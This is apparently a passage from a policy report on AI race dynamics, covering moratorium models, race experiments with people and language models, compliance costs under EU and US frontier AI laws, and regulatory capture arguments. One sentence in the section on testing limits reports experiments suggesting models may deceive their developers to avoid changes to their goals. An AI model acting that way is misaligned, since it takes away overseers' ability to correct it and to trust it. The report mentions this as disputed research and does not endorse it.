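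### How the gap affects a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* asks when two states would each choose to pause work on superintelligence. The gap in capability affects only their chances of winning. Racing gives a state an extra 0.15 in capability and, if it wins, a 15% risk of catastrophe. If its rival pauses, a state pauses too when

$$C \geq \frac{W}{1-s}\left(1-e^{-(1-s)/\sigma}\right)(1-P)-1$$

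where *C* is the cost of catastrophe relative to the value of winning safely, *W* is how much better it is to win than to lose, *s* is the safety level of a racing state (0.85), σ is technological uncertainty and *P* is the state's chance of winning when both make the same choice. A leader has a high *P*, so a lower cost is enough to make it pause. With *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, values that the paper uses in one of its examples, the minimum costs are:

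| Lead | Leader pauses if the laggard does | Laggard pauses if the leader does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| 0.2 | at any cost | 3.6 |

A wider gap makes the leader more willing to pause and the laggard less willing. If the harm from catastrophe is set at 2, two evenly matched states can sustain a moratorium, although racing would also be stable. With a lead of 0.1, the laggard races whatever the leader does, and the leader isn't far enough ahead to pause alone, so both race. With a lead of 0.2, the leader pauses while the laggard races. The leader still wins 62% of the time, and the risk of catastrophe is about 6%, compared with 15% if both raced.

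Under Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the leader becomes less willing to pause as its lead grows, which is the opposite of what the moratorium model predicts. The predictions differ partly because the states in the moratorium model choose once and compete for a single prize, while Fudenberg and Koh's race has no finish line. In the moratorium model, a leader with a large lead gives up little by pausing because it is likely to win anyway. In Fudenberg and Koh's race, a leader always earns more by getting further ahead, and if it pauses, a racing laggard narrows its lead.

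The models agree more closely about laggards. In the pacing equilibrium of Fudenberg and Koh's model, the laggard races until it catches up, and in the moratorium model it becomes more eager to race as it falls further behind. In both models, then, a careful leader can face a laggard that is still racing. In the moratorium model, a large lead protects the leader from most of the consequences. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader gains from waiting only if the laggard slows down after catching up or if the hazard alone is high enough to make waiting worthwhile.

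Which prediction fits AI better depends largely on whether a single breakthrough will decide the race. If it will, a developer with a large lead can pause and probably still win. If developers instead keep competing for customers year after year, the leader loses part of its lead with every month it pauses.

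## Experiments with people and language models in simulated races

AI race models differ on whether a developer that falls behind races harder or gives up, and on how the leader responds. Experimenters can test this by paying people to race each other. The experiment closest to these models is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, for which Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online and paired them, with each player representing a company. Of these, 340 finished the game, and the main analysis covers 338 players.

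### What the players stood to gain

The two companies in a pair had the same capacity. A Safe choice moved a company one step, and an Unsafe choice moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned 1.4 points more in that round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted nine rounds on average, and the company in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2. The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out everything it had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The loser kept its earnings from the rounds, however often it had chosen Unsafe.

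Players who make the same choice in every round can expect these payoffs:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

When the maximum risk is 60% or 90%, two players do far better if both stay safe. But the smallest lead wins the whole prize, so a player can gain a lot by occasionally choosing Unsafe. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, a player who chose Unsafe once against a rival who never did would win with only a 10% risk of a setback. That player could expect about 99 points instead of 59.

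### More risk, but no more caution

Domingos and Han preregistered their main hypotheses before collecting data. They expected players to be safer at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. They also expected people's attitudes to risk to predict how often they chose Unsafe, and measured those attitudes by having each person pick one of six gambles before the race. The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both levels of risk, and their choice of gamble did not predict how often they did so.

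The researchers added the 10% group later, because players weren't behaving as the original model predicted. This group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, and in simple comparisons it differed significantly from the other two groups. But those comparisons treated the two players in a pair as independent, although each was reacting to the other. Nationality also differed between the groups, with South Africans making up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group. The difference in Unsafe choices was no longer significant in regressions that accounted for pairing, nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

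### What predicted an Unsafe choice

After these null results, Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the 2,888 decisions players made from the second round on. In their main analysis, the rival's previous choice was the most robust predictor of what a player did next. Suppose a player is level with the rival, has just chosen Safe, and would choose Unsafe half the time if the rival had also chosen Safe. If the rival had chosen Unsafe instead, the player's estimated chance of choosing Unsafe would rise to about 65%.

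The preregistered form of analysis, which lets each pair have its own general tendency to play Unsafe, gives a smaller effect. The same player would go from 50% to 57%, with a p-value of 0.057. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The 57% estimate may be too low, since a pair's general tendency could itself come from the two players copying each other early on. The strongest predictor in this analysis was the player's own previous choice, and players who had just chosen Unsafe were less likely to choose it again.

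The evidence on race position is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, players who were further ahead tended to choose Unsafe less often. The coefficient was −0.296 (p = 0.048) when the regression included each player's first-round choice, and −0.238 (p = 0.113) when it didn't. Based on the first estimate, a player who would choose Unsafe half the time when tied would choose it 43% of the time when one step ahead and 57% when one step behind.

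After other kinds of rounds, this pattern fades or reverses. Adding up the coefficients from the regression that includes first-round choices gives the effect of being one step further ahead:

| Player's previous choice | Rival's previous choice | Effect of being one step further ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | −0.30 |
| Safe | Unsafe | −0.08 |
| Unsafe | Safe | +0.17 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | +0.21 |

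The paper's title overstates the result. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again than those who were behind.

### Why it is hard to learn about laggards from this game

In this game, a player can get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than the rival. Winners therefore played Unsafe more often than losers, by an average of 16 percentage points. For the same reason, a player who was behind had been the more careful of the two up to that point, which could mask any tendency to take risks after falling behind. Including first-round choices in the regression removes only part of this problem.

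In the experiment, a player half a step behind could catch up with one Unsafe choice if the rival chose Safe. A real developer may be behind because it has less computing power, and with a tenth of the leader's compute, it may not be able to catch up however many safety measures it skips. The experiment can't show what a developer in that position would do.

The payoffs also gave a player with no hope of winning a reason to choose Unsafe, because it earned 1.4 extra points a round and losers couldn't suffer a setback. A player who chose Unsafe while behind may have been trying to catch up or just collecting the extra points. The risk was private, since a setback cost the rival nothing. A developer that feared a catastrophe caused by its own system or a rival's would face a different choice. Domingos and Han list the private risk among the study's limitations and caution that their regressions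 show associations rather than causes.

### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse*, also co-written by Domingos and Han, tested seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the same game. Each model played 30 races against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. People chose Unsafe 56% of the time over the same rounds.

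The models also differed in how they responded to risk. For five of them, *Humans Are More Diverse* gives the share of Unsafe choices at each level, shown here beside the human figures from the second round on:

| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
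| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 reacted most sharply to risk, choosing Unsafe almost always at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. An evolutionary model of the game also predicts a sudden change, from 98% Unsafe at a maximum risk of 60% to 2% at 90%, but people showed no sign of one.

The researchers sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while nearly all the races played by the two Claude models fell into two of them. Simulating an industry with copies of one model would therefore leave out much of the variety among human players.

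GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano also played 180 races with three to five companies. When the prompt didn't describe the company's executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead, and 33% when it was last. When the prompt described the executive as willing to take large risks, it chose Unsafe more often in the lead (63%) than in last place (50%). The researchers suspect this is because companies that choose Unsafe more often tend to end up in front. For GPT-5.4-nano, position made little difference. The number of companies had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five. Changing the number of companies also changed the payoffs and the length of the prompt, so these figures don't isolate the effect of more competition.

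The description of the executive mattered far more than the company's position. Changing the description from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Because the results are so sensitive to the prompt, they are weak evidence about how a company would behave.

It is also unclear how well the seven models followed the race. *Humans Are More Diverse* reports a comprehension test only for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model that wasn't one of the seven. That model was right 97% of the time when recalling the rules, but only 22% of the time when updating the state of the race after a move and 17% of the time when calculating expected payoffs. The seven models may do much better.

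### When one side starts with a disadvantage

Economists have studied unequal competitors in contests where people spend money or effort to win a prize. In *Feedback in Dynamic Contests*, Goel, Yan and Zeidel (2025) had pairs of people bid for a prize in two stages, with both paying whatever they bid. If one player has bid 30 for a prize worth 100 and the other has bid nothing, their theory predicts that the one behind will give up 30% of the time. Players who were behind did get discouraged, but only once the gap was fairly large, and less than the theory predicted. Those who had spent more in the first stage also tended to bid more in the second, even though they couldn't get the earlier money back. A company that has spent billions on a race may likewise be reluctant to drop out.

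*Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* (Brox and Goller, 2024) studied a higher-stakes setting, analysing 4,776 professional darts matches from 2010 to 2020. As the skill gap widened, the weaker player performed worse. The stronger player performed slightly better, although standard theory predicts that a favourite will relax when the opponent is discouraged. *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests* found a similar pattern in an experiment. People invested equally against weaker and equal opponents, but less against stronger ones.

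These results count against the idea from patent-race theory that a leader slows down once its rival loses hope. But they are only indirect evidence about AI, because an AI developer that slowed down could save money and make its system safer, while a darts player gains little by easing off.

Brox and Goller also found that a head start improved the weaker player's performance without harming the stronger player's. If the same is true of companies, funding a company that is behind could keep it in the race without making the leader try less hard, though it would shrink the lead.

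Averages can hide very different responses to a disadvantage. In *Inequality and competitive effort* (2021), players with lower ability than their opponents reacted very aggressively. A second study varied the size of the disadvantage and found volatile behaviour, with weaker players either giving up or matching their opponents. Fonseca (2007) found that overall behaviour in unequal contests broadly fitted the theory, but individuals tended to bid either very high or very low. Even if laggards give up on average, a leader deciding whether it can be careful and stay ahead still has to account for any that keep competing.

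That laggard could also win. According to *Contests as Selection Mechanisms*, which tested its theory in the laboratory, a less able player who is less risk-averse can win at least as often as a more able one if the prize is large enough.

None of these contests offered a choice between safe and unsafe methods, so they show whether weaker players give up but not whether they cut corners. On that point, Domingos and Han cite earlier tournament experiments in which people often took greater risks when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took most of the prize. The two findings are compatible because a weaker player may put in less effort and still gamble, which can be easier than working hard.

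### A race with unequal speeds and a safety floor

None of these experiments combines players of unequal speed, a choice between safe and unsafe development, and an enforced safety floor. Domingos and Han propose extensions to their game, including monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdowns, but not unequal speeds. The game would be easy to adapt. The slow player would keep the original speeds of 1 and 1.5 steps, while the fast player would move either 1.2 or 2 times as quickly. For each of these two speed advantages, the experimenters could run one version with no floor, one in which only the fast player has to choose Safe, and one in which both do. The last version would need some way to break the rule, such as an Unsafe option with a chance of detection and a penalty, because otherwise the players would have nothing to decide.

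The payoffs would also have to change. Choosing Unsafe should no longer earn a bonus for a player who is sure to lose, and losers as well as winners should risk a setback. In some versions, a setback should cost both players money, to represent a shared disaster. With 50 pairs in each of the six basic versions, the experiment would need 600 people. Payments would total at most £4,200 at the original rates, which capped each person's earnings at £7. With groups of that size, researchers could detect large effects but would probably miss small ones.

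When the fast player moves twice as quickly, the slow one can't win even by choosing Unsafe every time. If slow players still chose Unsafe, exempting small developers from safety rules would add danger even where they couldn't overtake the leader. When the fast player is only 1.2 times as quick and has to choose Safe, the slow one wins if it chooses Unsafe in more than 40% of rounds. Players in the original game, who were equally fast and weren't required to choose Safe, chose Unsafe at least 56% of the time.

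## What safety compliance costs large and small developers

Existing laws most resemble the version of that race in which only the fast player has to choose Safe. They apply above thresholds for training computation, revenue, or both, and most small developers fall below them.

### Who has to comply

The EU AI Act covers the most developers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations and it can produce text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Its provider must document the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the provider must also notify the Commission and take steps to make the model safe and secure. Providers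 can show compliance by following a Code of Practice or by other adequate means. The code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to every provider, but the chapter on safety and security applies only if a provider's model poses systemic risk.

The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not?* reports that Epoch AI, a research organisation, had identified at least 201 models above the lower threshold and another 126 that might be above it. The lighter duties therefore apply to many developers far behind the frontier. A company that adapts somebody else's model usually avoids these duties. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, it becomes a provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computation used to make the original. If it adapts a systemic-risk model on that scale, it takes on all the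 systemic-risk duties.

California, New York and Illinois use a much higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that only a handful of models exceed it today and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. All three states also divide frontier developers by revenue. A large frontier developer, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

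| Law | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²³ operations | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | All of the above, plus notifying the Commission and managing systemic risks |
| California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois' SB 315 | 10²⁶ operations | Basic facts about each new model, incident reports |
| The same three laws | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | All of the above, plus a published safety framework and risk assessments (in Illinois, also a yearly independent audit) |

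A frontier developer with less revenue has few obligations. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the act in a database of AI laws, lists what such a developer must publish by the time it releases a model: its web address, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. The developer must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days and may not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. It doesn't need a safety framework, and it doesn't have to publish an assessment of whether its model could cause a catastrophe.

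New York and Illinois shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours. But the main penalty clauses in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois Senate's version of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* name only large frontier developers.

Most start-ups are not frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that the New York law doesn't count companies as frontier developers if they only use, host or build on other people's models. New York also exempts universities doing academic research.

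Revenue is a poor measure of a developer's capacity to comply. A new laboratory with $5 billion from investors but no revenue yet could train a model above the threshold and avoid the heavier duties. A supermarket chain's AI subsidiary with much less money would face those duties if it trained such a model, because its parent's revenue counts too.

California's legislators wrote that they exempted smaller companies behind the frontier to avoid burdening them, but added that such companies might pose catastrophic risks in future and require another law. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the sponsors of SB 53 responded to opposition by raising the bill's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropping a requirement for independent audits from 2030. New York first defined large developers by computation. According to Morrison Foerster's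 *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, it later switched to California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls Illinois's law the first in the country to require large developers to hire an independent auditor.

None of the three state laws sets a minimum level of safety like those in the race models, or makes developers wait before a release. A large developer writes its own safety framework and then has to follow it, so it could comply by following an undemanding one. In New York and Illinois, the fine is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in $3 million in about 80 minutes, so the fine alone would not deter it from breaking its own framework to get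 a few weeks ahead of a rival.

Which companies the thresholds affect will also change over time. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* puts the cost of 10²⁶ operations at roughly $100 million in 2023. If the price of computation fell by a hypothetical 30% a year, the same training would cost about $34 million in 2026 and $8 million in 2030, when quite small developers could cross the threshold.

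Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, object that a compute threshold can also miss capable models. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that reasoned before it answered, beat many frontier models at maths and coding, but its training almost certainly took less than 10²⁶ operations. They suggest choosing which companies to regulate by their annual spending on AI research or computing power, which would include the laboratory with $5 billion and no sales.

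### An estimate for the EU's rules

In December 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, the think tank The Future Society estimated how much developers of general-purpose models would spend to comply. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* used Article 28b, the European Parliament's draft, which was the strictest version under negotiation. The final Act differs, so the estimate gives a rough idea of the size of such costs, not exact figures for today's rules.

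For a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, The Future Society assumed that a developer would need five extra people for three months of internal testing, at San Francisco salaries. It assumed that the testing would take a third longer for every tenfold increase in computation. For outside testing, it asked experts and looked at audits in comparable industries. For documentation and quality management, it relied on the Commission's own impact assessment from 2021 and used the same amount for every model. Adding up the three parts gives:

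| Training operations | Internal tests | Outside tests | Documentation and quality management | Total | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €363,000 | €101,000 | €360,000 | €824,000 | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | €981,000 | 0.42% |
| 10²⁶ | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | €1,414,000 | 0.07% |

On these assumptions, compliance is close to a fixed cost. The largest model takes 100 times as much computation and 33 times as much investment as the smallest, but its compliance costs are only 1.7 times as high.

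The Future Society, which wanted stricter rules, called these costs negligible. They are negligible compared with the investment it assumed, which included buying all the developer's chips outright. It also assumed that staff for every model, even the smallest, would cost about €41 million, half of what OpenAI spent on staff in 2022.

Compliance could add a much larger share to a small developer's spending. Suppose a developer spends €6 million on staff and rents chips to perform 10²⁴ operations. If 10²⁶ operations cost about $100 million, the developer would pay about $1 million, or roughly €1 million, for computing. Compliance would then add about 12% to its total spending of €7 million, instead of 1.34%. The 1.34% estimate is therefore much less reassuring for a small company that trains its own models than for companies like OpenAI.

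The calculation includes the testers' salaries but not the time the developer spends waiting for them. That delay matters far more to a frontier developer than €1.4 million does. Internal testing takes three months for the smallest model and more than five for the largest. If a leading developer had to finish testing before releasing the model, it could lose most of a six-month lead over a rival that skipped the tests. Some testing can take place during training, so the delay could be anything from a few days to five months.

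### Official estimates and their critics

Official estimates of what AI rules cost mostly count hours of paperwork. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, examined several of them for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets. One covered a California privacy rule that makes businesses assess the risks of processing personal data. After talking to people in the industry, the state's economists estimated that this would take a business 120 hours in the first year. At an average wage of $56.40 an hour, that comes to $6,768. Rinehart notes that a small business without its own specialists might have to hire a consultant at $148 an hour, raising the cost to $17,760.

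He then asked three language models to play a compliance officer and estimate the hours themselves. These are their answers for the first year:

| Rule | Official estimate | Claude and Grok | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: risk assessments for personal data | 120 | 400–580 | 90–250 |
| California: automated decisions about people | 240–360 | 450–730 | 80–300 |
| Proposed federal rule: reports on advanced AI | 333 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) | 280 |

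Rinehart's results are weak evidence for his suggestion that officials systematically underestimate the burden. ChatGPT's estimate for the federal rule is lower than the official one, and so is most of its range for automated decisions. Rinehart also didn't compare any of the answers with the hours companies actually worked, and he calls the exercise a gut check. A better reason to distrust official figures is a 2018 review of 200 of them by the US Government Accountability Office, which found large errors in both directions. One estimate was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours.

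The federal rule was the only one of the three meant for frontier developers. The Department of Commerce proposed it under President Biden, and it would have required companies with the most advanced models or the largest computing clusters to report every quarter. The department expected this to take 5,000 hours a year in total, or 333 hours per company if there are 15 companies. Industry groups objected that this was far too low, and the head of a payments company put the cost at between $570,000 and $815,500 a year. Even the higher figure is less than 1% of a $100 million budget. Claude's 1,140 hours would cost about $169,000 at the consultant's rate.

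None of these estimates covers SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. The most expensive new requirement in the three laws is probably the Illinois audit, which only companies with more than $500 million in revenue have to pay for. Even if the audit cost ten times what The Future Society expected for outside tests of the largest models, it would take about 1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. New York and Illinois also charge large developers pro rata shares of the cost of administering their laws. This is a proportional cost if the shares depend on revenue, or a fixed cost if every company pays the same amount.

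### A budget of $10 billion and a budget of $100 million

Suppose a stricter rule costs each developer $10 million a year plus 5% of its annual budget. A developer with $10 billion pays $510 million and keeps 94.9% of its budget. One with $100 million pays $15 million and keeps 85%. The larger budget was 100 times the smaller one before the rule and is about 112 times as large afterwards.

Nearly all of that change comes from the fixed cost. The ratio would hardly move if the fixed cost were $1 million, which is closer to The Future Society's estimate, and it would fall if the law exempted the small developer:

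| Case | Large developer has left | Small developer has left | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | $10,000 million | $100 million | 100 |
| Both comply, fixed cost of $10 million | $9,490 million | $85 million | 112 |
| Both comply, fixed cost of $1 million | $9,499 million | $94 million | 101 |
| Only the large developer complies | $9,490 million | $100 million | 95 |

The small developer does not come close to the large one in any of these cases. The rule can still determine whether the small one survives, since losing 15% of its budget might leave it without the staff it needs to finish a product.

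Suppose the rule also makes developers wait three months before each release. The large developer's $510 million compliance bill equals about 19 days of its spending, while the wait lasts about 91 days. The two aren't quite comparable, because the developer can build its next model while it waits and use the finished one for its own research. But customers can't buy the finished model during those months. If an exempt rival is three months behind, the two companies release equally capable models on the same day, even if the one that waited is far richer.

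Exempting small developers from fees and paperwork does little harm to a leading developer, but exempting them from a waiting period could erase its lead. It makes sense to exempt small developers from these fixed costs, which hurt them most, and to apply any waiting period to every developer whose model is dangerous enough to need one.

### The measured costs of safeguards

The proportional cost of 5% in that example is invented, but Anthropic has published figures on how much computation one safeguard uses. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes separate models that check users' questions and the system's answers for dangerous content, such as help with making chemical weapons. They added 23.7% to the computation needed to answer users and made the system refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor that adds about 1% to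 computation and refuses 0.05% of ordinary requests. It saves computation by running a simple check on every conversation and passing only the suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more computation. These figures come from the company that built the system and cover one kind of misuse.

This cost is proportional, but the research that reduced it was a fixed cost. A developer that spends $2 billion a year on answering users would pay $474 million for the older version and about $20 million for the newer one. It could spend $450 million a year on the research and still save money. A developer that spends $20 million on answering users would save only about $4.5 million. Only the large developer has much reason to pay for the research, but once it publishes the method, the small one can use it too.

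Safety training also takes computing power, and it can make a model worse at other things. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained the language model GPT-3 to be more helpful, truthful and harmless. The main version of this training took about 1.6% as much computation as GPT-3's original training. At first the model did worse on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation, but mixing in some of the original kind of training greatly reduced the decline. Computing costs rise with the size of the model, while much of the cost of collecting examples and ratings from people is fixed. These figures are several years old and come from a system that only wrote text, so they provide little evidence about the cost of training a system to act safely when it works for hours on its own.

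Outside testing is mostly a fixed cost. The Future Society expected it to cost only four times as much for a model that took 100 times the computation. It also warned that universities and non-profits were doing most of this work at the time, so what developers paid then did not reflect market prices. Outside testing can also cause a delay, because testers need access to a nearly finished model.

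The Future Society did not estimate the cost of security, although Article 28b required developers to ensure cybersecurity. Part of this cost should be fixed, because a spy agency that wants to steal a model won't use weaker methods against a small developer, so a small developer may need the same defences as a large one. The cost of guarding data centres rises with the number a company has. A company that rents computing power pays for the guards through its rent, so a small developer can share that cost with the cloud provider's other customers.

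### What money does not yet buy

A developer with enough money can look for rare failures. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of a million, testers need about three million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A large developer can afford to simulate that many, but a small one may not be able to.

But Article 28b also required "appropriate levels" of interpretability and of corrigibility, which means that people can correct the model. The Future Society calculated only the cost of testing for these properties. Nobody could have calculated the cost of achieving them, because no reliable method exists for making a highly capable system corrigible. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, extra spending on safety always buys more safety, but when a problem is unsolved, extra spending only improves the chance that somebody finds a solution.

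Even testing has limits that money doesn't remove. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that researchers disagree about which properties of a model are dangerous and how to measure them. Some experiments suggest that models may deceive their developers to avoid changes to their goals, but researchers dispute whether these results predict how models behave in ordinary use.

Some problems also appear only after users have found new ways to abuse a system or other companies have come to rely on it, so running a thousand copies for a day is not the same as running one copy for three years. A larger budget can't replace that time, but a developer that is six months ahead can use some of its lead to watch how its system behaves.

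### How small developers can borrow safety

Small developers can copy safety methods that larger companies publish, such as the two-stage check for misuse, without paying for the research behind them. They still need engineers who can adapt a method to a different model, and a company that regards a safeguard as a competitive advantage may not publish it.

Outside evaluators let several developers share the same specialists. A start-up that releases one model a year can hire an evaluator for a few weeks to test whether the model helps people make weapons, instead of employing a permanent team of biologists. The evaluator can then reuse the tests for its next client. Small developers lose this saving if there are too few evaluators and the largest developers book all their time.

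A start-up can also build its product on a larger company's model, through that company or a cloud provider, and get the provider's misuse filters and security with it. For most start-ups this is the cheapest way to offer a reasonably safe product, but it doesn't help a laggard that wants to build its own frontier model. A company that instead downloads a model and runs it on its own computers keeps the effects of any safety training but loses the filters that the original developer runs on its servers.

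*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* argues that AI systems will make compliance cheaper. They could look for weaknesses in other models, run standard safety tests, follow changes in the law, write transparency reports and correspond with regulators. Most of these tasks have fixed costs, so automating them would help small developers most. AI systems couldn't provide physical security at a data centre or replace tests that require human judgement. If a rule made developers wait six months before distributing their most advanced models, AI systems couldn't shorten the wait.

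The same paper proposes an "automatability trigger", a clause that delays a rule until software can do most of the work of complying with it. Its example is a law against exporting models that would help an untrained person make a dangerous pathogen. Checking a model for this now requires human experts, whom a small developer might not be able to afford. Under the proposal, the law would take effect only once every regulated company had access to an automated test that cost at most $10,000 per model and had false-positive and false-negative rates of no more than 1%. The $10,000 limit is about a tenth of The Future Society's estimate for outside testing of the smallest model it considered. A trigger would let the law cover small developers at a price most could pay, instead of exempting them as a revenue threshold does.

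If five out of 1,000 models were dangerous, a test with a 1% error rate would probably catch all five but would also flag about ten harmless ones. Human experts would then have to examine about 15 models, which is still far less work than examining 1,000. The more serious drawback, which the paper acknowledges, is that the dangerous models might arrive before the automated test does, in which case the law would do nothing when it was most needed.

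Automation may also help the largest developers first. They can use their best models for compliance work before anyone else has access to them, and they have more computing power to run them. The paper suggests giving companies that build compliance tools early access to restricted models, and it warns that a few sellers could otherwise charge high prices. Without such an arrangement, a small developer might have to buy its compliance software from a larger competitor.

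## Evidence from other industries on whether regulation favours large firms

Many investors in start-ups argue that safety rules protect the industry's leading companies by making it too expensive to challenge them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, calls start-ups "Little Tech" and warns that dominant companies use their political influence to secure laws that keep newcomers out. In the Technology Policy Institute's *Little Tech, Big Challenges*, Matt Perault of a16z says that small and large model developers won't bear compliance costs equally. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), in *The Evidence Gap*, add that differing state laws make it harder for start-ups to compete with companies that can afford to deal with all of them.

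As a precedent, a16z cites the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking law the United States passed after the 2008 financial crisis. More than 1,000 small community banks have closed since then, while the largest banks have grown. This is weak evidence by itself, because the number of American banks had been falling since the 1980s.

The argument that regulation favours large firms is more persuasive because leading developers have been asking for rules for years. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate in 2023 that AI companies should be regulated. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and outside evaluators inside each company, and would limit the pace of development. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a cold reception outside Anthropic.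 David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, had said in response to Amodei's first essay that if the companies insisted on a regulatory framework of their own, it would be "just another bid for regulatory capture".

The column that quotes him, Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), notes that Amodei's first essay asked for audits but didn't mention liability for the harm a product causes. It argues that an audit is a fixed cost, which a large company can easily afford, whereas liability grows with the harm and would cost Anthropic more than a start-up.

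The same column is less convincing when it names Meta as the competitor with the most to lose. Meta made over $60 billion in profit last year, so the price of an audit could hardly hurt it. A rule restricting open models, which anyone can download, could hurt Meta, but the harm would come from the restriction rather than the cost of compliance.

Townhall's *Congress Wants to Hand Big AI a Government-Protected Monopoly* (2026) objects that slowing everyone down would keep the leading companies in front. That depends on the kind of slowdown. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Amodei's proposals include a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a powerful new model to develop its successor. An equal wait for everyone would preserve the leader's advantage, but a limit tied to the progress of safety research could let companies that are behind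 catch up.

Both sides have money at stake. In *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, a critical survey of the firm's investments, Johnston (2026) reports that the firm helped launch a $100 million fund for political campaigning.

Supporters of the rules reply that frontier laws, like the thresholds in the previous section, leave out most small companies. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, describe these laws as setting rules for "just a few" companies and consider them far too narrow. But whether small companies are left out depends on where the threshold is set. In October 2026, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported Sacks's objection to a draft bill by Anthropic that set the threshold at 10²⁵ operations. He thought that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon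 Valley, but that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies. On that point, at least, he and Anthropic disagree less about whether to regulate frontier companies than about which companies count as frontier.

### Why a large firm may want a rule that costs it money

a16z suspects the large developers of what economists call "raising rivals' costs". A rule costs every firm money, but if it drives some out of business, the survivors get their customers. A surviving firm gains from the rule if its profit from those customers exceeds its compliance costs.

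In an invented example, a large firm has 60% of a market, a medium firm has 20%, and ten small firms have 2% each. Each percentage point of market share brings in $1 million a year in profit. When the small firms close, the large and medium firms divide the small firms' customers in proportion to their existing shares.

| Yearly cost of the rule | Profit of each small firm | Profit of the medium firm | Profit of the large firm |
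|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | $2 million | $20 million | $60 million |
| $1 million per firm | $1 million | $19 million | $59 million |
| $3 million per firm | Closed | $22 million | $72 million |
| $6 million per firm | Closed | $19 million | $69 million |
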